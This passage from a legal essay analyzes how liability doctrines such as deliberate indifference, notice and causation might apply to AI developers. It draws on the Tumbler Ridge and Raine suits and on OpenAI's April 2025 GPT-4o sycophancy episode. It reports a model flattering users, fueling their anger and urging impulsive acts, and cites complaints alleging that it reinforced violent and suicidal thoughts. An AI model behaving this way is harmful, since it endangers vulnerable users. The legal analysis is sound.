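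*City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988) addressed how to identify the final policymaker. James Praprotnik, an architect who worked for the city, claimed that his supervisors had transferred him and later laid him off because he had appealed an earlier suspension. Four justices concluded that a judge must identify the policymaker from state and local law, and a majority adopted that approach the following year. A supervisor does not make final policy if someone higher up can review his decisions. But if the policymaker approves both a decision and the reason for it, the decision counts as the city's.

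A failure-to-train claim also depends on what policymakers knew, since the plaintiff has to show that they disregarded the risk. If a sergeant knows that recruits misunderstand the rules on shooting, that alone does not put the city on notice. This is why O'Connor thought it important in *Canton* that the police chief had received no complaints about medical care in the jails.

No state law names the person who makes final policy on an AI developer's tests or incident reports. A court would have to look at the company's bylaws, its safety framework and how the company works in practice. The company writes most of those documents, so it could give final authority to an executive who rarely sees a test result. The justices in *Praprotnik* partly addressed this kind of maneuver by noting that a city is also liable for a custom so settled that it works like law, whatever the official rules are.

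### Schools and the official who could have acted

Alida Star Gebser was in eighth grade in Lago Vista, Texas, when she joined a book discussion group led by Frank Waldrop, a high school teacher. After she started high school, he began to abuse her sexually. She told nobody at the school. In October 1992, the parents of two other students complained to the principal about suggestive remarks Waldrop had made in class. The principal held a meeting, where Waldrop apologized. The principal warned him to be careful but did not tell the superintendent, who was responsible for sex discrimination complaints. In January 1993 a police officer discovered the abuse and arrested Waldrop, and the district fired him.

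In *Gebser v. Lago Vista Independent School District* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against Gebser, who had sued the district under Title IX. It held that a district owes damages only if an official with authority to correct the problem had actual notice of it and responded with deliberate indifference. The principal had heard about offensive remarks, but the majority thought this was plainly not enough to alert anyone to the abuse of a student.

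The majority reasoned mainly that Title IX works somewhat like a contract, in which a school accepts federal money and promises not to discriminate. Before the government can cut off the money, it must tell the school about the violation and give it a chance to comply. The majority thought it would be odd to let a plaintiff win damages, perhaps larger than the federal grant, from a district that had never known of the problem. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that districts could avoid liability by making sure they did not find out. Lago Vista had no formal procedure for such complaints, though federal rules required one.

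The *Gebser* rule is easier for plaintiffs than the policymaker rule because an official who can fix a problem may rank well below the person who sets policy. At a developer, that official might be the engineer on duty who can switch off a model. But the rule is also harder for plaintiffs because constructive notice does not count, so they cannot win by showing that the engineer should have known.

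### Companies and pooled knowledge

Companies already face a broader rule in ordinary private law. If an employee learns something that matters to her job, the law generally treats the company as knowing it. Cases are harder when several employees each know a harmless-looking part of the truth.

A Bank of New England customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by giving a teller several smaller checks at once. The bank did not report these withdrawals, although federal law required it to report cash transactions of that size. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The federal appeals court in Boston approved this instruction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), reasoning that companies divide their work and information among many people. But the jury could not combine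 employees' knowledge to find that the bank had broken the law willfully. That finding required proof that an employee had willfully failed to report or that the bank as an organization had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected pooling employees' knowledge in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The government alleged that a contractor had falsely claimed to have no conflicts of interest while it advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The statute punished knowing falsehoods, and the court worried that pooling would make a company liable for one even if no employee knew enough to recognize that the claim was false.

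*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) contrasts pooling with the identification doctrine, under which a company knows only what its "directing mind and will" knows. The identification doctrine resembles the policymaker rule for cities more closely than pooling does.

An engineer at a developer may know that an agent sometimes deletes old files when a disk is full, while a salesperson knows that a hospital is about to connect the agent to its archive. If the two never speak, nobody at the company has disregarded a danger to patients, and it would be a stretch to call the company deliberately indifferent based on those two facts alone. But if managers knew that the company sold agents to hospitals without asking engineers about known faults, they would have disregarded the risk that nobody would connect such facts. Pooling employees' knowledge seems a reasonable way to show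 what the company could have learned, but it is a poor substitute for showing that somebody ignored a danger.

### Willful blindness

Some people avoid knowledge on purpose. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with deep fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied nearly everything but its appearance. SEB had made that fryer for sale outside the United States, so it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He did not find SEB's American patent.

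SEB sued Pentalpha and its parent company for inducing others to infringe the patent. An appeals court upheld a verdict for SEB on the ground that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. It held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, and that deliberate indifference to a known risk is not knowledge. Willful blindness is an acceptable substitute, however, if the defendant

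- subjectively believed there was a high probability that the fact existed, and
- took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

SEB still won because the evidence met this stricter test. Pentalpha's president knew a good deal about patents, and the justices saw no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

Willful blindness is a stricter test than deliberate indifference to a known risk. It requires a person to believe that a fact is probably true, while a known risk can be fairly small. It also requires the person to do something to stay ignorant, while a person can be indifferent by doing nothing. If a developer's managers believe that its agent probably deletes backups and cancel the test that would confirm it, they are willfully blind. If they have heard of the risk and never get around to a test, they may be deliberately indifferent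 but are not willfully blind.

*Global-Tech* interpreted a patent statute, so it does not raise the standard in other fields. But it shows that a plaintiff cannot rely on deliberate indifference where the law requires knowledge. A legislature that made developers liable only for "knowing" violations would therefore protect many who had ignored serious warnings.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On February 10, 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and eleven-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account because of what she had written there.

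The parties agree that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, people at the company reviewed it, and OpenAI banned her but did not tell the police. They also agree that she then opened a second account. They disagree about what the reviewers concluded and who made the decision.

The parents of Maya Gebala, a twelve-year-old who survived with a severe brain injury, sued OpenAI first, in a British Columbia court in March. They alleged that the company had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). On April 29, seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco, and their lawyers said they were withdrawing the Canadian claim (National Post, *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against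 OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026).

The families allege, in a summary by their American law firm, Edelson PC (2026), that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning." They allege that a specialized safety team then concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged OpenAI's leaders to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the leaders overruled the team. They also allege that OpenAI again did nothing when Van Rootselaar continued the same conversations on a second account.

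Much of this concerns a user's misuse of ChatGPT, but the families also allege that the model misbehaved. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the Gebala complaint describes GPT-4o as built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts.

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police, but that based on what they could see then, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but the company discovered the second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. It has since made its referral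 criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under the new criteria.

Early press reports fall between the two versions. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some of them wanted to contact the police, which suggests that the reviewers disagreed. Their disagreement is weaker evidence that OpenAI knew of a planned attack than a firm conclusion would be, but it is still evidence that someone raised the danger.

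The table shows how each version would fare under the rules described above.

| Rule | The plaintiffs' version | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Final policymaker | Satisfied if a top executive made or approved the decision | Depends on who made the decision |
| Official with authority and actual notice | Satisfied, since leaders heard the team's warning and could have called the police | Someone with authority reviewed the account but saw no credible and imminent plan |
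| Pooled employee knowledge | Satisfied, since the reviewers' conclusion counts even if leaders never heard it | Includes violent conversations, but no imminent plan and nothing from the second account |
| Willful blindness | Doubtful, since leaders rejected a warning and did not avoid hearing it | Not satisfied |

On either version, somebody who could have contacted the police knew about the account, so under the *Gebser* rule the dispute is over what that person knew rather than their rank. OpenAI could compare itself to the principal in Lago Vista, who knew of offensive remarks but not of the abuse. That comparison is weaker if the safety team reached the conclusion the families describe, because the leaders would then have heard a warning about the very harm that followed. They might still escape liability under *Farmer*'s subjective test if they honestly thought the team was wrong.

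In the Florida State University suit, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans, Law360 reported. That argument would be hard to reuse in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI staff had read some of the shooter's conversations and thought them serious enough for a ban.

### Naming the people who decided

On September 2, 2026, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints. The April suits had blamed the company's "leadership." *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the new complaints go further, alleging that Altman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, approve decisions about police referrals. One teacher's complaint says the decision in this case was made by "Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command," and that Altman ratified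 it. British Columbia's suit also alleges that leaders rejected a recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

The suits include negligence claims, which do not depend on the policymaker rule. The plaintiffs may have named senior people for other reasons, such as California's managing-agent rule for punitive damages. But the wording would also fit the policymaker rule for cities, if a court applied it here. If Lehane had final authority over referrals, his decision would be OpenAI's policy, just as the county prosecutor's decision was the county's policy in *Pembaur*. If a subordinate decided, the plaintiffs would need the claim about Altman, and under *Praprotnik* they would have to show that he approved both the decision and the reason for it. An executive who merely saw a list of closed accounts would not have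 ratified the decision. The allegation is also tentative, because the teacher made it "on information and belief," a phrase lawyers use when they have grounds for a claim but no direct knowledge.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon also denied that public relations played any part. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself and work to define the standards for referrals. If true, this rebuts the claim about Lehane, but the plaintiffs may argue instead that Kwon was the policymaker. Kwon did not say that he made the decision about this account. A court applying the policymaker rule would want to know whether he or anyone else above the investigators could overrule them.

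The plaintiffs may not need to identify the decision-maker if they challenge the threshold itself. O'Leary said that OpenAI made no referral in June 2025 because the account did not meet its standard for one. A standard that the company adopted for all its investigators is a policy in the ordinary sense, regardless of who applied it. The plaintiffs would then have to show that those who set it disregarded a known or obvious risk of missing dangerous people. OpenAI's later changes to the threshold cannot prove what it knew in June 2025, but its discussions of the threshold before that date could be important evidence.

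No court has decided which version is true. On September 18, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because the witnesses, records and most of the relevant law are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument does not address what OpenAI knew. If it succeeds, Canadian judges may never need to consider an American rule about policymakers.

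In the latest reported ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all of the shooter's conversations and ordered their release on December 8 with narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order excludes the conversations about weapons and explosives for now, and the parties have fourteen days to meet about sealing those. Corley wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

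The logs and their dates should help show what the June reviewers could have read. A detailed plan on the first account would make OpenAI's conclusion that there was no credible and imminent planning much harder to defend. A plan that appeared only on the second account would not show what any reviewer knew if, as OpenAI maintains, nobody there was aware of that account before the shooting.

### Knowledge that only a machine holds

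Even so, OpenAI's computers had the second account's conversations. This raises the question of whether the company "knew" what was in them, which courts seldom faced when someone had to read a file to learn its contents.

In another suit against OpenAI, Adam Raine's parents allege that the company's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that no meaningful intervention followed. In a stalking case described by Edelson PC, a woman alleges that the system flagged her former partner for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer then restored his account. If that is true, notice is easier to establish in the stalking case, because a person saw the warning and made a choice about that individual user, which doesn't happen when nobody reads an alert.

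Perrier proposes to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it could find out. Each method of establishing a fact, such as a search of the logs followed by a check, gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + T/R) × (1 − E)

Here T is the time or other resources the method is expected to take, R is a reference value suited to the situation, and E is the method's total error rate. The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available method. The company has constructive knowledge of the fact if that score passes a threshold, even if nobody used the method. It has actual knowledge only if it ran the method and the result was reliable enough.

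For example, suppose a developer wants to know whether a user it banned has returned. A search takes one hour, and the reference time is 24 hours. The search misses 10 percent of returning users, and the check that follows is wrong 5 percent of the time. The total error is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 percent, and the score is 0.96 × 0.855, or about 0.82. That is above a threshold of 0.8, so the developer should have known. If the same search took thirty days, the score would fall to about 0.03 and the developer would have an excuse. These numbers are invented, and the formula doesn't supply the reference time or the threshold, which are legal judgments about how hard a company should look.

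In one of Perrier's examples, a medical device maker has a monitoring system that checks whether fewer than 0.05 percent of its devices fail. When the system reports 0.1 percent, Perrier concludes that the company has actual knowledge of a possible defect and would be reckless to ignore it. In another example, a bank keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering to save money while its competitors use much better ones. Perrier would attribute constructive knowledge to the bank, so a company could not avoid that attribution simply by declining to build a good monitor.

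The proposal works better for a measured failure rate than for a warning about one person. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning a shooting. A monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It produces about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Yet its overall error rate is 0.1 percent, and if it works instantly, its score is 0.999. A court that relied on that score would conclude that the developer "knew" about each flagged user, when nearly all of them were harmless.

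Perrier also wants companies to check that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which would help. For a typical flagged user, a well-calibrated monitor would report a probability of about 0.1 percent, too low for anyone to call it knowledge of a planned attack. The human review in June 2025 matters so much because a person who reads the conversations can tell the rare real threat from the thousands of false alarms.

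Counting everything a machine holds would also leave notice with very little meaning. If a court treated a chatbot as an employee whose knowledge counts as the company's, its developer would be deemed to know everything in its logs, including every word users had typed.

A more sensible approach would be to treat unread alerts as evidence about the developer's safety practices. Suppose managers know that ten thousand alerts about violence are waiting for two reviewers. Although they know nothing about any particular user, they know that serious warnings are going unread. If they leave the queue as it is, they have disregarded a risk, much as policymakers do when they leave an obvious need for training unmet. The victim would still have to prove that a prompt review would have made a difference, even though the shooter's own act was also a cause of the harm.

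### Warnings that do not travel upward

Warnings from people can also fail to reach policymakers. The principal in Lago Vista never told the superintendent about the parents' complaint. A junior tester may report a failure to a manager who wants to meet a launch date, and the manager may describe it to executives as a minor issue. Under a strict policymaker rule, the company would then have no actual notice, even though several of its employees understood the danger.

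Employees are also less likely to pass on bad news if they expect to suffer for it. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 could discourage their former colleagues from reporting problems, whatever the reasons for it.

Corporate law gives directors some reason to make sure that safety information reaches them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court held that directors must make a good faith effort to set up a system for monitoring a risk so central to the business. That duty protects the company and its shareholders, so a customer sickened by the ice cream could not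 use it to recover damages.

For AI developers, the ordinary rule that a company knows what its employees learn in their jobs seems better than a search for the final policymaker. A company that hires a team to assess threats should not be able to claim ignorance of the team's conclusions because an executive never read them. But under this rule, a developer without such a team would appear to know less than a developer with one, so constructive notice has to cover that case. If a developer releases a model to millions of people and assigns nobody to receive warnings, the risk of missing a serious warning is obvious to anyone with the authority to assign someone.

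## What response is enough to avoid liability

To prove deliberate indifference, a plaintiff must show that an institution both knew of a danger and disregarded it, so courts examine what the institution did once it knew. They judge the response by the information available at the time. A reasonable response avoids liability even if it fails to prevent the harm, as *Farmer v. Brennan* held for prison officials.

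### What a school did for LaShonda Davis

In December 1992, a boy in LaShonda Davis's fifth-grade class in Monroe County, Georgia, began trying to touch her and making sexual remarks. According to her mother's complaint, LaShonda and her mother reported him repeatedly, and the principal knew. LaShonda's grades fell, and her father found a suicide note she had written. The harassment ended in May, when the boy pleaded guilty to sexual battery. Her mother alleged that the school had never disciplined him and had taken more than three months to let LaShonda move her seat away from his.

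In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let a mother's suit over a classmate's harassment of her daughter go forward under Title IX, the statute at issue in *Gebser*. The Court held that a school can owe damages for one student's harassment of another if the harassment is serious enough to deny the victim equal access to education and the school is deliberately indifferent to it. It defined deliberate indifference as a response, or a failure to respond, that is "clearly unreasonable in light of the known circumstances."

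The word "clearly" separates this test from negligence. A school may do less than a reasonable principal would have done and still avoid liability, as long as its response was not clearly unreasonable. The majority added that victims have no right to a particular punishment for the harasser, and that a school may refrain from discipline that would expose it to a lawsuit by the accused student. A judge can also end a case before trial if no jury could find the response clearly unreasonable. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the dissenters, called these limits a fence "made of little sticks" and thought they would not hold.

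*Davis* also requires that the school have substantial control over the harasser and the setting. A developer has far more control over its model than a teacher has over a ten-year-old, since it can change how every copy behaves at once. A three-month delay would therefore be harder for a developer to defend than for a school, at least where a fix or a temporary restriction was available.

### Repeating a measure that has failed

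In *Vance v. Spencer County Public School District* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that a school district does not act reasonably if it keeps using a method it knows is failing. Students had harassed Alma McGowen since sixth grade, and one stabbed her in the hand with a pen. Staff at her Kentucky school usually responded by talking to the offenders, but the harassment continued, and the district never investigated her mother's formal complaint. The court upheld a jury's award of $220,000.

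The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (2007) reached the opposite result in *Porto v. Town of Tewksbury*. Staff in a Massachusetts school system knew of sexual conduct between two students and had taken steps to keep them apart, but another encounter took place in a school bathroom. A jury found the town liable, but the appeals court overturned the verdict. It reasoned that a measure's failure does not prove that choosing it was clearly unreasonable, and that a plaintiff cannot win just by arguing that the school could have done more.

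The decisions are compatible because the Kentucky staff had seen their method fail repeatedly, while the Massachusetts staff had better reason to think theirs was working. So an institution can start with a weak measure but cannot keep relying on it after learning that it does not work. Nor can the measure be too weak, since the standard at a minimum rules out responses that cause students to undergo further harassment or leave them vulnerable to it (Suski, 2021).

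A school usually learns that a measure has failed when the victim complains again. A developer can often find out sooner by using the conversations that exposed the problem as tests. If it adds a safeguard and the model still fails half of those tests, the developer knows, as the Kentucky school did, that its measure has failed, but it knows this before anyone else is harmed. A developer that never repeats the conversations will lack that knowledge, but a plaintiff could argue that the need to check was obvious.

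### Why courts leave program design alone

Judges are reluctant to decide what a good training program should contain. The *Canton* majority thought federal courts were unsuited to the task, and the *Connick* majority warned against letting them "micromanage local governments." A police academy has limited time, so an extra day on mental illness may mean one less day on firearms, and someone who looks only at the injury will tend to overlook that tradeoff.

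Developers face similar tradeoffs. A model that refuses every question about overdoses will give dangerous information to fewer suicidal users, but it will also leave nurses and worried parents without answers. A court that ordered stricter refusals after one death would have trouble counting the people those refusals might harm.

With this deference, a court that will not ask whether a program is good may end up asking only whether it exists. A department can then defend itself with a manual and a list of officers who attended a lecture. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) found evidence of a similar problem in employment law. Across 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures. Employment cases use different legal tests, but judges deciding them face much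 the same temptation.

*Woodward*, the Illinois jail suicide case, shows one way to avoid the problem. The jury could find that staff ignored the contractor's written procedures, and it didn't have to design a better suicide prevention program to do so.

Lawyers already advise AI companies to keep good records of their testing. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that companies with robust, documented testing will be in a much better position in court, and warns that a "paper trail will make or break a company." Records of real testing deserve that weight, but test reports are poor evidence of safety if no result could have delayed a launch. A court could ask, without having to design a test itself, whether bad results had ever changed a release and whether the company had followed its own criteria.

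### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a substantial testing program when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including a new use of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. During training, a model's answers are scored, and the model is adjusted to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. People often reward agreement, so training on their ratings can push a model toward flattery.

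According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change in the model update looked beneficial on its own, but together the changes seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's guidelines for model behavior discouraged it, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance on its models but had not made that work part of its release process. It chose to launch because of the positive user results, and later called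 this "the wrong call."

The company acted quickly once the problem was clear:

- On Thursday, April 24, it began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- Over the following two days, staff watched early use and user feedback.
- By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

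A claim of deliberate indifference based on OpenAI's launch of the model would probably fail. A tester's sense that something is off does not identify a danger, and OpenAI had other evidence to the contrary. A plaintiff's best argument is that the company knew of the general risk and released the model without measuring it. That argument seems much stronger in negligence, where a jury could decide that a reasonable developer would have measured the risk or listened to its experts.

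OpenAI's response after the launch looks reasonable under either standard. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so delaying the response by even a week could have exposed many more people to the sycophantic model. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

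But withdrawing the update only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine died on April 11, about two weeks before the update was released, so his family's complaint cannot be about the version OpenAI withdrew. If the earlier version was also dangerously sycophantic, as the plaintiffs allege, a fast response to the April update does not rebut their claim. OpenAI's response may even help later plaintiffs, because the company acknowledged on May 2 that such behavior raised mental health concerns and that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice."

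California's evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them. The state's highest court has declined to apply that rule to strict product liability claims. Many of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim both, so the same repair could be admissible in one trial to prove strict liability but not negligence.

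### The safeguards in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In their amended complaint of October 22, 2025, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards by revising the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Futurism reported their allegation that ChatGPT was previously instructed to refuse conversations about self-harm, but that under the May 2024 revision it was instructed to stay in the conversation. They also allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from a list of prohibited content in the February 2025 revision, about two months before Adam died. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) also describes that allegation.

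In a summary titled *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the family's side asserts that OpenAI made both changes to increase user engagement, and that this changes the case from "reckless indifference" to "intentional misconduct." That would be a more serious level of fault and, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported, could increase the damages. As in the other ChatGPT suits, the *First Amended Complaint* also includes claims that require neither state of mind.

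In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI maintains that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly and took reasonable steps to protect users. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) notes that Adam also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

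The hundred referrals could help either side. They are evidence that the safeguard was actually in use, which favors OpenAI. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had also classified 377 messages as self-harm content, and that ChatGPT often did not offer crisis resources. If someone at OpenAI knew that a teenager kept returning to the subject despite dozens of referrals, the case would look like *Vance*, where the staff kept talking to the same offenders. If only the software had flagged the messages, OpenAI could compare itself to Tewksbury and argue that nobody knew the safeguard was failing.

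The alleged changes to the Model Spec are potentially more damaging, because removing a protection known to work is worse than failing to invent one. But the family would have to show that the earlier rule protected people. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, so a developer might sensibly prefer a model that listens and encourages the person to get help. The reasons recorded at the time would matter a great deal, since advice from clinicians would support OpenAI's choice, while a memo about keeping users online longer would support the family's account. Because the Model Spec describes intended behavior, the family would also need evidence that the revisions changed what ChatGPT actually did.

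No reported ruling has decided whether OpenAI is liable or whose account of the safeguards is correct. The Raines opposed joining their case with the others, but in February 2026 the judge overruled them and paused all twelve suits until a coordination judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question at the start of December, according to The San Francisco Focal.

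### Five responses to the same failure

Suppose a developer learns from tests and user reports that its chatbot handles suicidal users badly in long conversations. It estimates that the chatbot gives them about 1,000 harmful replies a week. The table compares five responses over the next twelve weeks, using invented numbers. A warning reduces harmful replies by 5 percent, and a filter the developer knows is weak blocks 30 percent. Retraining and retesting cut harmful replies by 90 percent, but they take six weeks, and the old model stays in use during that time. Withdrawal takes one day.

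The last two columns assume that a user who received one of these replies can prove an underlying wrong and causation.

| Response | Harmful replies in twelve weeks | Deliberate indifference | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12,000 | Liable | Liable |
| Add a warning | 11,400 | Probably not liable at first, but probably liable after learning that the warning barely works | Probably liable |
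| Add a filter known to be weak | 8,400 | Probably not liable if the filter is temporary, uncertain if the developer stops there | Probably liable if a better precaution was affordable |
| Retrain and retest | 6,600 | Not liable | Probably not liable, unless leaving the old model in use was careless |
| Withdraw the model | About 140 | Not liable | Not liable for the response, but possibly liable for a careless release |

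The standards differ most for the warning and the weak filter. A suicidal fifteen-year-old is unlikely to close a conversation because of a line of text under the chat box, so a jury could easily find the warning careless. American product liability law also generally does not let a warning excuse a danger that a reasonable design change would have removed. Under *Davis*, however, the warning counts as a response, and a court might hesitate to call it clearly unreasonable until the developer had seen it fail.

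The weak filter is a harder case because the developer knows from the start that it misses 70 percent of the harmful replies. It is still sensible to install the filter while engineers work on something better, because it blocks 300 harmful replies a week. If the developer cancels the better fix and keeps the filter, the developer begins to resemble the school in *Vance*. *Davis* sets no deadline, so it is hard to predict how soon a court would say so.

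Even retraining can be careless if the developer does nothing else in the meantime. If the developer also used the weak filter for the first six weeks and removed it when the new model arrived, it could reduce the total from 6,600 harmful replies to 4,800. A jury in a negligence case could reasonably ask why the developer did not do both. Under deliberate indifference, that omission would rarely matter, because serious work on a fix is usually enough to avoid liability.

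Withdrawing a chatbot prevents more harmful replies than any other response, but negligence law does not always require it. Some users may depend on the chatbot for work or for help with a disability, and a restricted version might protect suicidal users with less disruption to everyone else. The case for withdrawal is stronger when an older, safer model is ready to replace the current one, as OpenAI believed was true in April 2025.

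A developer that wanted only to avoid liability for deliberate indifference would have little reason to do more than post the warning. The warning would prevent 600 of the 12,000 harmful replies, and the developer would be fairly safe from liability until it had evidence that the warning was not working.

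## Proving that the deficient practice caused the harm

Even if a developer disregarded a known danger, it is not liable for a particular injury unless the plaintiff also proves that the deficient practice caused that injury. For example, a company's failure to test how its chatbot treats suicidal teenagers does not cause a shopkeeper to lose money on the chatbot's bad tax advice.

A plaintiff suing a city has to show that the deficient policy was the "moving force" behind the violation, which the U.S. Supreme Court in *Canton* took to mean a direct causal link. The jury must decide whether the injury would still have happened if the city had run the same training program without the identified gap. A plaintiff therefore cannot prove causation just by showing that an ideal program would have prevented the injury.

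In Geraldine Harris's case, a jury might have believed that a shift commander who had taken a course on emotional illness would have called an ambulance. But nobody at the station followed the city's written hospital rule, so perhaps a course would have made no difference either.

O'Connor added that the plaintiff must show more than "but-for" causation. A but-for cause is anything without which the injury would not have happened. In Harris's case, that includes her speeding and the city's decision to have a police station. O'Connor feared that a loose causal test would let courts impose on cities preventive duties that had little to do with the Constitution. She wrote the main opinion on this problem eight years later.

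### The sheriff's great-nephew

Early on May 12, 1991, Jill Brown's husband was driving her home from Texas to Bryan County, Oklahoma. When they saw a police checkpoint, he turned back. Deputy Sheriff Robert Morrison and Reserve Deputy Stacy Burns chased the truck, by their account at more than 100 miles per hour. Brown's husband testified that he did not know anyone was following him.

When the truck stopped, Morrison pointed his gun at it. Burns, who was unarmed, twice ordered Brown to get out. She stayed in her seat, so he grabbed her arm at the wrist and elbow and forced her to the ground. The fall severely injured her knees, according to Kamerzel's summary of *Board of County Commissioners of Bryan County v. Brown*.

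Burns was the son of Sheriff B. J. Moore's nephew. Burns had pleaded guilty to assault and battery, resisting arrest, public drunkenness and driving offenses. Oklahoma law allowed a sheriff to hire someone with that record, since none of the offenses was a felony. Moore had obtained reports on Burns's past but testified that he had not read them closely. He let Burns make arrests but not carry a weapon or drive a patrol car.

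Brown sued the county under Section 1983. The jury found that Burns had arrested her without probable cause and used excessive force, and that the county had been deliberately indifferent in both hiring and training him. An appeals court upheld the verdict on the hiring claim alone. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4 in 1997, according to Oyez.

O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that Moore's check of Burns's record was inadequate and that Burns might have been an "extremely poor candidate," but held that this did not establish liability. Every injury by a city employee would have been avoided if the city had never hired the employee, so a but-for test would bring back the vicarious liability that the Monell rule forbids. Brown had to show that a proper check would have led a reasonable sheriff to conclude that excessive force was a "plainly obvious consequence" of hiring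 Burns. Showing that careless checks make a violation by some deputy more likely was not enough.

Justice David Souter, in dissent, thought the jury believed Moore had read the whole record. O'Connor replied that this made no difference, because a sheriff who knowingly hires a man with a poor record is not necessarily disregarding a high risk of this particular harm.

The requirement that the harm be a plainly obvious consequence of the decision is formally part of the test for fault, but meeting it also helps prove causation. If a harm was highly predictable from a decision and then happened, a jury has good reason to infer that the decision caused it. A pattern of similar harms also helps, because it makes a cause peculiar to one officer less likely. Brown could show neither a highly predictable harm nor a pattern, and the evidence suggested that Moore had screened his other deputies adequately.

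She eventually won in 2000, when the appeals court upheld the judgment because the county had failed to train Burns, a claim the justices had not considered. A jury could more easily trace a badly judged arrest to his lack of training in the use of force than to his old misdemeanors.

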